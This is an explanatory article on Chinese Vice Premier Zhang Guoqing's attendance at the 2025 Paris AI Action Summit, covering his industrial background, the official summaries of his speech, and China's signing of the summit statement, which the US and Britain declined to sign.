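# Zhang Guoqing's speech for China at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

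## Who is Zhang Guoqing, and why did China send him to Paris?

Zhang Guoqing is a vice premier of China. He spoke for his country at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. He attended as the special representative of President Xi Jinping, which gave him a higher standing than an ordinary head of delegation. China signed the summit's non-binding closing declaration, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

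The summit was the third in a series. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where twenty-eight countries signed a declaration. It concentrated on the dangers of misuse and loss of human control of the most capable AI systems. South Korea followed with an interim summit in Seoul in 2024, dropped "safety" from the name and added innovation and inclusion to the themes. France moved further in the same direction. In July 2024 Hadrien Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained the French thinking in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, citing a report by the French government's AI commission that largely dismissed the extreme risks as hype. The commission suspected that such fears served to justify barriers protecting the leading companies, most of them American. One of the commission's leaders was also organising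 the summit.

President Emmanuel Macron invited India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to co-chair. The French plans leaned towards money and access. Rojas (2025) reported for the news agency AFP, in *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit*, that Macron's office promised announcements of "massive" investments and wanted to raise 2.5 billion euros over five years for a public-interest foundation. An expert group was still due to report on the possible extreme dangers of general-purpose AI, according to Africanews (2025), but the organisers had widened the debate well beyond safety. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, listed the five themes as public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. This agenda suited an official who deals with factories every day much better than Bletchley's would have.

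### From Norinco to the Politburo

Zhang, a native of Henan province born in 1964, first held political office at 48. Until then he had spent his career at Norinco, the state arms maker. According to *Zhang Guoqing*, a short official biography from the World Economic Forum, he earned a degree in electronic engineering and then studied international trade before joining Norinco as a project manager for equipment projects in the Middle East. He worked in the Tehran office as assistant to the chief representative and later became director of the Middle East division. During those years he also earned a doctorate in economics from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

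Accounts of Zhang's time leading Norinco can be confusing because two companies share the name. China Daily's *Zhang Guoqing* (2018) distinguishes the China North Industries Corporation from its parent, the China North Industries Group Corporation. China Vitae's *Wen Gang*, a directory page that lists the posts of several Norinco managers, says Zhang became president of the subsidiary in 2004 and general manager of the group in 2008. He stayed until 2013. In 2011, the group became the first Chinese arms conglomerate to reach 300 billion yuan in annual revenue.

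His political rise was quick. He became deputy Party secretary of the south-western city of Chongqing in 2013 and its mayor in January 2017. A year later he was mayor of Tianjin, the port city near Beijing, and in September 2020 he took charge of the Party in Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east. In October 2022 he joined the Politburo, a body of 24 senior officials near the top of the Chinese Communist Party. He was one of four people with a defence-industry background to join that year. In the previous term, nobody with that background had risen above the much larger Central Committee, according to a count by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

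Zhang has been one of China's four vice premiers since March 2023. His portfolio covers industry and information technology, state-owned enterprises, and emergency management, including workplace safety. He still held the post in November 2026, when he toured makers of instruments and medical equipment in Shanghai and talked about industrial innovation, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*Chinese vice premier stresses sustained improvement in industrial innovation capacity*, 2026). He also had diplomatic experience before Paris. Two months before the summit, he had returned to Iran to meet its president, Masoud Pezeshkian.

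### What he has said about AI in China

Most of Zhang's recorded remarks on AI come from inspection tours of factories and laboratories, after which state media or the hosts publish an official summary of what he said. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a newsletter article on his appointment as envoy, includes several of these remarks from the years before the summit.

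The earliest of them dates from 2018, when Zhang was mayor of Tianjin and visited the AI institutes of two local universities. At Nankai University he toured laboratories for industrial, medical and flying robots. At Tianjin University he saw underwater gliders, smart-grid systems and self-driving vehicles. He told both institutes that he wanted them to become world-class and to find ways of turning research into products that would pay for more research.

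As vice premier he carried this over to manufacturing. In October 2023, in Shaanxi province, he called for AI to support "new industrialization", the Party's phrase for upgrading industry with digital technology. His most specific remarks came in April 2024 in Anhui province, where he visited the robot maker EFORT, the carmaker Chery and the AI company iFLYTEK. He asked for a coordinated plan covering both general-purpose AI models and specialised ones for a single field. He also wanted AI products used in the country's key industrial chains, the networks of suppliers and manufacturers behind goods such as cars. In Gansu in October 2024 he spoke about small and medium-sized firms and urged officials to be "scenario-driven", which meant starting from a concrete job in a plant and looking for the AI application that suits it.

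This did not change after Paris. In October 2025, Zhang visited firms in Zhejiang province that work on solid-state batteries, optical instruments and industry-specific AI models. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges efforts to boost growth of specialized enterprises* (2025) reports that he called for using AI in research and design, in production and to improve industrial processes. A month later, in Guizhou and Chongqing, he also called for home-grown industrial software, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges manufacturing sector shift toward digital, intelligent development* (2025). In June 2026, on another tour of Zhejiang, he called for faster development of "intelligent agents", AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses deep integration of sci-tech, industrial innovation* (2026).

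None of these accounts contains a remark about dangers from AI itself. The risks Zhang discussed in Anhui were industrial accidents, and Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses industrial chains' high-quality development* (2024) reports that he recommended information technology to prevent them. His safety remarks in Zhejiang in 2025 concerned ageing chemical plants and a petrochemical base in the city of Zhoushan.

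These accounts probably don't reveal much about his private opinions. A few paragraphs on a factory tour are unlikely to include views on losing control of AI, and editors choose what goes into an official summary. The accounts are much better evidence of what his job is. His language also changed when the occasion was diplomatic. At a ministerial meeting of Asia-Pacific economies in July 2026, he promised work on a "fair and equitable global AI governance system", in the words of Xinhua's *China stands ready to deepen digital, AI practical cooperation with all parties* (2026).

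### The official reasons

China's government traced the trip to a joint statement on AI and global governance that Xi and Macron issued on 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit to France. According to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024), the two presidents agreed to promote the development and security of AI and to act against its "potential and actual risks". They wanted governance that was flexible enough for a fast-changing technology and protected personal data and users' rights. They also wanted to build on work at the United Nations and help states, especially developing countries, defend themselves against cyber threats.

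In the statement, China also said it was willing to attend the summit that France would hold in 2025. In return, it invited France to the World AI Conference, its annual gathering in Shanghai, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *France and China Sign Joint Declaration on AI* (2024). When Macron visited China in December 2025, the two presidents cited the 2024 text again in a new declaration on global governance, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published.

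China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named Zhang as the country's envoy on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. In a one-sentence notice, it announced that he would travel to France from 9 to 12 February at the host's invitation (*President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council*, 2025). Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian gave the reasons at that day's press briefing, when a reporter from the state-owned China Daily asked what China expected from the summit (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2025*, 2025).

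Lin Jian, the spokesman, first mentioned the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi's October 2023 statement of principles for governing AI worldwide, and then the agreement with Macron. He said Zhang's attendance was "a step to implement the common understandings between the two presidents" and would also show China's responsible attitude as a major country in AI.

The aims Lin listed were all diplomatic. China wanted more exchange with other countries, a consensus on cooperation, and progress on carrying out the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, which provides for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. It also wanted countries to come to the 2025 World AI Conference and help shape a governance framework with broad support. Lin did not mention Zhang's industrial portfolio or say why China was sending him instead of one of the other three vice premiers.

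### Why this vice premier?

China's reasons for sending Zhang can only be inferred, and the strongest evidence is his rank. According to Geopolitechs, the head of China's delegation at Bletchley was a vice minister of science and technology without the title of special representative. Fifteen months later, China sent Zhang, a Politburo member who had that title. This was a large step up, but it does not by itself show that Beijing had come to care more about AI governance. Xi had made his commitment to Macron in person, so sending a junior envoy would have been awkward.

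The rise also looks smaller because the press had expected someone more senior. On 4 February Rojas listed another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, among the most prominent guests, and Africanews still named him on 10 February, the day the summit opened. Ding outranks Zhang because he sits on the Politburo's Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. He also oversees science and technology policy and had spoken for China at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. The Foreign Ministry's briefing does not show whether the early reports were wrong or Beijing changed its plan.

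If there was a change, it replaced a science official with an industry official. Commentators emphasized Zhang's industrial background. Geopolitechs described him as a "pro-AI industry official" who sees AI mainly in terms of industrial development, and asked, without answering, what the choice meant for China's approach to governance. Dang, in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit*, introduced him as the vice premier in charge of industrial policies. China's state broadcaster used nearly the same description in CGTN's *China voices support for AI multilateralism at Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), so foreign observers had not invented the label. Value the Markets' *JD Vance is delivering a keynote speech at Paris AI summit* instead interpreted his presence as a sign of Beijing's interest in shaping global AI standards.

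Zhang's record at home supports the description of him, but the motive for sending him is a guess. China may have chosen him simply because the summit's focus on investment and the spread of AI suited his portfolio. His trip does not mean that he had taken over AI policy from Ding, who discussed the development and governance of AI with Tim Cook and other foreign business leaders in October 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that Ding also welcomed their support for the World AI Cooperation Organization, the international body that China had proposed in July 2025.

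### DeepSeek and the meeting with Macron

Zhang arrived when Chinese AI was attracting unusual attention. In January 2025 the start-up DeepSeek had released a chatbot that, in Dang's account, rivalled OpenAI's ChatGPT at a fraction of the training cost. The release increased the audience's interest in whoever came from China, but it does not explain why China took part, since China had promised to attend eight months earlier. Rojas reported that Macron's office was in talks about bringing DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to Paris. According to Value the Markets' *Trump's AI ambition and China's DeepSeek overshadow an AI summit in Paris*, the organisers invited him, but shortly before the opening it was still unclear whether he would come.

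DeepSeek and France's leading AI company, Mistral, had both made their models open-source, free for others to use and adapt. Africanews observed that this aligned China's interests with those of Macron, who hoped to weaken American firms' hold on the market. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the outlet that France was trying to place itself "a little bit in between the U.S. and China" to gain leverage and show its independence.

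Macron received Zhang on Monday 10 February. Zhang passed on Xi's greetings and said that China was ready to carry out what the two presidents had agreed and to develop relations over the next 60 years. Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative, a sign that the French side had noticed Zhang's rank. He also said that France firmly upheld its "strategic autonomy" and wanted more dialogue with China on peace and global challenges. All this comes from a Chinese source, Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). CGTN's shorter *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025) leaves out the thanks and the remark about autonomy. Both outlets date Zhang's summit speech to the same Monday.

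## What did Zhang say in Paris, and how much of it is on record?

China does not appear to have published a full text of Zhang's speech. The main records are two short official summaries in English. Xinhua covers the speech in six sentences and CGTN in five, and neither quotes him directly. It is unclear how long he spoke.

The two summaries are probably not independent. They cover almost the same points in the same order, and the small differences in wording look like two translations of one Chinese text. For instance, Zhang asks for more "inclusiveness and benefits" in Xinhua's version and "inclusiveness and universal benefit" in CGTN's. Their agreement is good evidence of what the Chinese government wanted to report, but weak evidence that Zhang said nothing else. A fuller account in Chinese may exist.

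Other speeches at the summit are better documented. The French government published the complete text of Macron's speech closing the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), including an aside about how many French speakers were in the hall. The United Nations posted Secretary-General António Guterres's speech "as delivered" (Guterres, *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*). Chinese state media also publish full speeches, at least when Xi is the speaker. In July 2026 Xinhua ran the full text of his keynote at the World AI Conference, Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. They may have only summarized Zhang's speech because that is their usual practice for a vice premier.

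Coverage from outside the mainland's state media doesn't fill the gap. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, repeated several of Xinhua's points in nearly the same words. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, took part in the summit, but its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers the speech in only two sentences, which add no points to Xinhua's account.

### The reported speech, point by point

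Xinhua's account opens with Zhang saying that China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI, and so to build "a community with a shared future for mankind". This phrase is the main slogan of Xi's foreign policy and does not commit China to anything specific on AI. It describes an international order in which countries treat their fortunes as linked and deal with common problems through dialogue. Chinese officials often use it when they argue against rival blocs.

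Zhang, who is in charge of industry, also called AI "an important driving force" for a new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation. This part of the speech is closest to what he says on factory tours, but the wording is standard in Chinese official documents, so it does not reveal much about him.

Zhang then turned to China's record, saying that China had always taken part in AI cooperation and governance "with a highly responsible attitude". The Foreign Ministry had said the same before the trip. Neither summary gives an example, but one was available. At another event in Paris on the same Monday, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying pointed out that China had attended the Bletchley summit and had followed other countries' work on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Her remarks are in *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), a report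 by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University.

Zhang offered the Global AI Governance Initiative as proof of China's contribution, saying in Xinhua's version that it "proposed China's solution and contributed China's wisdom". It is the only policy document that either outlet reports him mentioning. China (2025) submitted the Initiative's Chinese text to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in November 2025. The text begins with the huge opportunities of AI, followed immediately by its "unpredictable" risks and complex challenges. It describes AI governance as a task for every country that bears on the fate of all humanity. It says countries should give equal weight to development and security, reach consensus through dialogue, and build governance that is open, fair and effective. The opening ends with the "shared future" slogan. Zhang's offer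 to promote development, safeguard security and build a shared future is close to a condensed version of this opening.

State media kept promoting the Initiative after the summit. Three days later, the China Daily article *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025) cited analysts who thought the Initiative had become more relevant because the United States had stayed out of the summit's collective pledge.

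Zhang then addressed the international community. Xinhua reports four requests:

- to uphold the principle of developing AI for good
- to deepen "innovative cooperation", which probably means cooperation on innovation
- to make AI more inclusive and spread its benefits
- to improve global governance

CGTN reports the last three but not "AI for good". The requests are all so general that hardly any government would object to them. The one about governance could have been the most contentious, but it doesn't specify who should govern AI or by what rules.

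The summaries differ most over Zhang's invitation. Xinhua reported that he invited developer communities from around the world to the Global Developer Conference, which was to run in Shanghai from 21 to 23 February. According to CGTN, he welcomed "all parties" to the 2025 World AI Conference, also in Shanghai. Because the two invitations are for different groups, it seems more likely that Zhang mentioned both events and each editor kept one than that one outlet made a mistake. If he did mention both, each summary omits at least one sentence of the speech.

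### Safety or security?

Zhang talks about "security" in both English summaries, but the Chinese word was almost certainly *anquan*, which means both security and safety. An English reader might think of armies, spies or hackers, but *anquan* can also refer to a factory without accidents or an AI system that does not harm its users.

Translators differ in how they render *anquan*. Fu Ying's Paris remarks were about AI *anquan*, which the English version, Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), translates as "safety" throughout its opening. The context makes that meaning clear, since she was speaking in a session on the science of AI safety, alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. She also discussed a new Chinese network of research institutions, which its members presented in Paris as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. In Chinese she called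 it a network for AI "development and *anquan*". Its English name, according to Concordia AI, is the China AI Safety & Development Association, which reverses the order of the two words.

The Initiative uses *anquan* in both senses in a single sentence. It first calls on countries to hold to a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" concept of *anquan*, which is the language of Chinese diplomacy about security between states. It then calls for giving equal weight to development and *anquan* in AI, where "safety" would fit at least as well.

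The word was also used broadly in China that month. On 28 February the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China, which Concordia AI reports placed AI risks under "public security", together with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity. Workplace safety is part of Zhang's portfolio. His promise to "safeguard security" could therefore have included the safety of AI systems, and the English wording is no reason to think that he meant only national security. The summaries do not give enough context to tell which meaning he intended, so translating the word as "safety" would not justify crediting him with a warning about advanced AI.

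### The United Nations and the Global South

The English summaries of Zhang's speech don't mention the United Nations or the Global South (developing countries as a political group), although anyone who follows China's AI diplomacy would expect him to support a central role for the UN and the interests of the Global South. The closest they come is his request for inclusiveness and wider benefit. Chinese officials often mean developing countries by this language, but it could also refer to poorer people or smaller firms within any country.

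Both themes are well documented elsewhere. In later passages of the Initiative, China asks for a stronger voice for developing countries and supports discussion of an international AI institution within the UN framework. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a China-led resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping a country get the skills, data, computing power and institutions to build and use AI itself. The Foreign Ministry's mention of the Global Digital Compact before the trip, which Reuters also reported, fits these themes.

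Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier senior to Zhang, gave the clearest recent statement of China's position in his Davos speech on 21 January 2025, less than three weeks before the summit. According to Concordia AI, Ding praised the UN's past role in governing nuclear and biological technology and argued that it should play a similarly central role in AI. He said that AI must serve all countries, including those in the Global South, and must not become a "game for the rich".

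Ding was also much more direct about danger. He called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a highly probable but neglected threat, and said that China would not take part in reckless competition. He rejected the idea that safety holds back development, comparing safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI considers the rhino remark significant because top Chinese officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and earlier uses of the term in finance coincided with concrete government action.

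On the evidence of the official summaries, describing Zhang's speech as UN-centred or aimed at the Global South is an inference from Chinese policy, though he may well have raised those themes. These positions could easily be attributed to him because he represented the same government within the same month and others at the summit raised similar points. Guterres told the leaders on Tuesday that most developing nations were being left "out in the cold", according to the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in France, 10-12 February*. The first paragraph of the Paris statement, in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), refers to digital divides and the UN's development goals.

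### The dinner at the Élysée

One account does have Zhang praising the UN in Paris, at a dinner Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on 10 February. According to *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*, an article on the Turkish news site Harici, the American vice president left when Zhang "began praising trade and the UN". Harici took the story from the British newspaper The Telegraph, which cited Dominique Seux, the only French journalist at the dinner. Seux said that Vance clearly perceived the speech as "pure anti-Trumpism".

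Harici's version is therefore third-hand. The original witness, Seux, was well placed to hear what Zhang said but could only guess why Vance got up.

Worldcrunch, a news site based in Paris, contradicts Seux on the timing. It reports that Vance left the room just before Zhang took the floor. If so, Vance may have been snubbing China or may have had an unrelated reason to leave, but he cannot have been reacting to praise of the UN. Worldcrunch does not report what Zhang said, so it neither supports nor contradicts Seux's account of the speech's content.

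Reports from the American press pool, the small group of reporters who travel with the vice president, do not settle the matter either. In *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 10, 2025*, David Sanger of The New York Times recorded that Vance's motorcade reached the palace at 8:26 pm for an "informal working dinner". The pool did not go in, and Sanger sent his last report of the day at 9:11 pm without mentioning a departure. The next afternoon Cat Zakrzewski of The Washington Post, who had taken over from him, heard Vance and Modi discuss the dinner. Modi called it "a very good get together", and Vance agreed that it was "very nice" (*Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*). These polite remarks in front of reporters do not amount to a denial, and no explicit denial from Vance or the Chinese side is known.

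Seux's report of what Zhang said is plausible, but it rests on a single witness. Chinese officials routinely express support for trade and the UN. Guterres was in Paris that evening and attended a working dinner hosted by Macron, evidently the same one, so a compliment to the UN would have been ordinary courtesy. The remarks could still have sounded pointed to an American guest, because the Trump administration had just withdrawn from the World Health Organization and was in a dispute with Europe over steel tariffs.

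The dates don't settle whether Zhang's dinner remarks and the reported speech were the same. Macron, Modi, Vance and Guterres all addressed the leaders' session on Tuesday, but Xinhua and CGTN place Zhang's speech on Monday, the day of the dinner. If they are right, he spoke either during Monday's public programme or at the Élysée dinner, and the official summaries could be a version of the dinner speech that leaves out trade and the UN.

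Zhang may not have given separate remarks at the dinner. Xinhua says that he spoke "at the AI Action Summit" and treats his meeting with Macron separately, without mentioning a dinner. An invitation to the world's software developers would also have been odd at a dinner for presidents and prime ministers. And "Monday" could be a mistake for Tuesday that both outlets repeated because they worked from the same text. Two separate sets of remarks still seem somewhat more likely. Until a fuller text turns up, the praise of trade and the UN should be attributed to the dinner and not quoted as part of the summit speech.

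### What the summaries leave out

The Xinhua and CGTN summaries both have Zhang referring to "opportunities and challenges", but they mention no specific danger from AI, such as misuse by criminals, job losses or loss of human control. They also mention no limits on frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, such as tests before release or a level of risk at which a developer should stop. In both summaries, China offers no money and sets no deadline. The only date given for any future action is that of the developers' conference in Shanghai.

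Zhang could have cited more specific Chinese work on AI safety. In December 2024, according to Concordia AI, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed voluntary commitments to fund dedicated safety teams and test their models for dangerous weaknesses. In January, a Chinese standards committee published a draft plan that included future standards on loss of control. Two weeks after the summit, the government listed AI safety among the risks to monitor in its revised National Emergency Response Plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies.

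Editors may have cut such material from the summaries. Six sentences cannot hold much, and Chinese official summaries tend to keep the approved slogans and drop the detail. Ding's Davos speech is some evidence against this explanation, because his warnings were made public less than three weeks earlier and Beijing evidently did not mind people reading them. If Zhang had said anything as striking as "gray rhino", Xinhua would have had little reason to leave it out. He is therefore somewhat more likely to have said little about risk, though editors could easily have cut a passing remark or a sentence or two about the UN.

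## What did China sign, and why did the United States and Britain decline?

On 11 February 2025, China signed the Paris statement, in full the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. This short list of shared aims committed China to about as little as Zhang's speech did. It has no legal force, sets no deadlines and provides no way to check whether a country complies. A footnote in the French presidency's press release (Élysée, 2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

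The leaders probably bargained little over the text in Paris. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the EU's member governments approved it on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Zhang left for France on 9 February, so Beijing had most likely seen the wording and decided to sign before he travelled.

The signatories agreed on six priorities:

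- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- keeping AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that improve work and labour markets
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- reinforcing international cooperation on governance

The statement includes three practical measures. The largest is a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, meant to support shared data, open tools, computing power and training. China is not among its nine founding members, which are Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. On energy, the signatories welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency. The agency's head, Fatih Birol, promised to launch it on 10 April, according to Climate Action. On jobs, the signatories supported a network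 of observatories to study how AI affects employment, training and working conditions.

The statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and note the voluntary commitments that came out of them. They promise to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity", which roughly means keeping false or manipulated content from spreading. They make no new promise about the most capable models, whereas the British government had presented the Bletchley declaration to the UK Parliament as a first shared understanding of those models and their risks.

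In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli says that safety seemed "to have disappeared" from the official documents. That is slightly too strong, because they include a paragraph on safety, though it mostly looks back. She also reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious.

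### How well did the text suit China?

Much of the statement matched China's diplomatic positions. The signatories stress the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries with capacity-building, the subject of the UN resolution that China had sponsored in July 2024. They reaffirm their commitment to the scientific panel and the global dialogue set out in the Global Digital Compact, which China's Foreign Ministry had listed among its aims before the trip. They name the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as one of the next "milestones" for AI, along with meetings in Kigali, Thailand and Geneva. They also favour open AI models, as long as the models comply with each country's own rules. This suited China, where DeepSeek develops open models.

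Other passages fit less well with China's positions. The signatories want AI to be "human rights based", and they want global governance to take into account matters including human rights law, gender equality and linguistic diversity. An Associated Press report, published by the Los Angeles Times as *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, called China's signature a "surprise move" because of its human rights record. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), a report by the German broadcaster DW, also said some observers were surprised.

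The statement also calls for a "multi-stakeholder" approach, in which companies, researchers and civil society help make the rules alongside governments. China prefers to leave the main decisions to states. Cao (2025), in *China pursues AI development benefiting all*, quotes a Pakistani analyst who praises China's "emphasis on national sovereignty in AI governance". The Paris statement does not use the word "sovereignty", and its nearest equivalent is a line about countries having "ownership" of their strategies.

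Beijing does not seem to have been embarrassed by the statement's language on human rights and a multi-stakeholder approach. Xinhua, its state news agency, repeated the phrases without comment in *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025). Beijing had little reason to hide them, since the statement does not define a human-rights-based AI system or give anyone the power to judge whether a country has one. A footnote also links the multi-stakeholder dialogues to the World Summit on the Information Society, an existing UN process.

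Signing therefore did not require China to change a law, spend money, open a laboratory to inspectors or restrict a model. The text also excluded military uses, the most sensitive subject. The main drawback for Beijing is that critics can now quote the human rights language back at it. In return, China got international recognition for its Shanghai conference and a place alongside France, Germany, Japan and India in a group that the United States had declined to join.

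### How many countries signed?

The best-supported count for the summit statement is 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The same list appears in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada and in the French version, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). Cao gives the same figures. All 27 EU members are listed individually and make up nearly half of the countries.

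Some of the confusion began with the French presidency's first English release, which had 73 numbered entries. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces them. Thirteen were organizations missing from the later list, including the UN, the OECD, several research institutes and campaign groups, and the AI company Hugging Face. The first release also listed Estonia twice and left out Cambodia, so its 58 country entries covered only 57 countries.

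Sources use the figure of 61 differently. CSIS counts 61 "countries and regional blocs", one more than the corrected list, while Climate Action counts 61 countries and adds the two unions to reach 63. Late signatures might explain the difference. The Élysée told reporters on the day that more countries could still join, according to a Reuters report that Business Recorder published as *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

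The lowest figure comes from the website of the State Council of China (2025), which refers to leaders and "high-level representatives from more than 30 countries" signing together with heads of international organisations. This probably counts only the countries that sent someone senior, so it need not conflict with the "around 60 countries" in Xinhua's report on the signing. Every version of the list includes China and omits the United States and Britain.

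### China's explanation

The day after the summit, the state broadcaster CCTV asked about the statement at the Foreign Ministry's daily briefing. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that signing "shows our positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025). He gave no other reason and did not discuss the passages on human rights. He also summarised Zhang's speech in much the same terms as the state media, again without mentioning the UN or the Global South.

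Guo made the outcome sound more flattering to China than it was when he claimed that the summit "spoke highly" of China's work on the UN capacity-building resolution. Individual speakers may have praised that work, but the signed text does not. It acknowledges "United Nations General Assembly Resolutions" in general, in a long list of initiatives that also includes the work of the G7 and the Council of Europe, and it does not credit China with any of them. Guo was right that the text mentions the Shanghai conference.

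A reporter from AFP then asked about the American refusal and Vance's remarks on "authoritarian regimes". Guo replied that China took AI safety and security seriously, wanted AI technologies to be open-source and had helped developing countries build capacity. He did not criticise Washington for not signing, but he said China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" and "overstretching the concept of national security". The second phrase is a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls, although Guo did not mention them.

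### Why Britain declined

The same day, a British government spokesperson said the government "agreed with much of the leader's declaration", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But the government thought the text offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security".

Neither of Britain's objections was to a particular sentence, and for months ministers did not identify one. Lord Vallance repeated the two points almost word for word in a written answer on 26 February, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 29 April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked him in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted removed. He promised to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025).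 When another peer asked in July, Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, replied in a letter that again used the February wording.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with. Downing Street denied suspicions that it simply wanted to stay close to Washington. "This isn't about the US", a spokesperson said, and LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes the further explanation that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". According to a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, Downing Street said that it was "not aware of the US reasons or position".

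The evidence is mixed on whether Britain was simply following the United States. *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a Financial Times report reposted by Unique Tokens, quotes a person close to the British government who called the wording "too restrictive". That is hard to reconcile with the public complaint that the wording was unclear and incomplete, and it sounds more like an American objection. But Britain did sign the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, and a government that only wanted to copy the Trump administration would have had good reason to avoid an environmental agreement. The official reasons are probably genuine but may be incomplete.

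### Why the United States declined

The American government does not appear to have published a formal explanation. The most direct evidence is second-hand: an official from a country that signed, who attended the talks on the text, told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. CSIS reports that they also objected to the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges in the statement, which has "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title. This is plausible, since the Trump administration was removing diversity programmes at home and had announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement.

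Many reporters looked for the reasons in Vance's speech to the summit at the Grand Palais on 11 February. He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He spoke mainly about regulation, warning that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off and criticising two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR privacy rules, for burdening American companies. He also promised to keep American AI free of "ideological bias". He did not reject all international rules, but wanted ones that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it".

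The speech explains the administration's outlook better than it explains the refusal. Hallam presents it as a list of American reservations, but the passages he quotes are about European law, censorship and foreign technology. The Paris statement contains no regulation that could stifle a company. Academics quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* suggested one possible link between the speech and the refusal, which is that some people might see "ideological bias" in the call for inclusive AI that follows international frameworks.

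Vance also warned governments against buying technology from "authoritarian regimes". He did not name China, but his examples were CCTV cameras and 5G equipment, both important Chinese exports, which he said were cheap because they were heavily subsidized. He argued that working with such regimes "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that wants to seize its information infrastructure. Zhang was sitting a few yards away, according to the Guardian. Vance left after his speech, before the next speaker, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

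Britain and the United States therefore declined for different reasons, as CSIS also concluded. Britain wanted the statement to do more, while the United States reportedly wanted parts of it removed.

No official or leaked account of why the United States and Britain refused to sign mentions China's signature as a reason. Vance's warning was about buying Chinese technology, not about signing alongside China. All three countries had signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, although the United States then had a different president.

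### The statements on work and military AI

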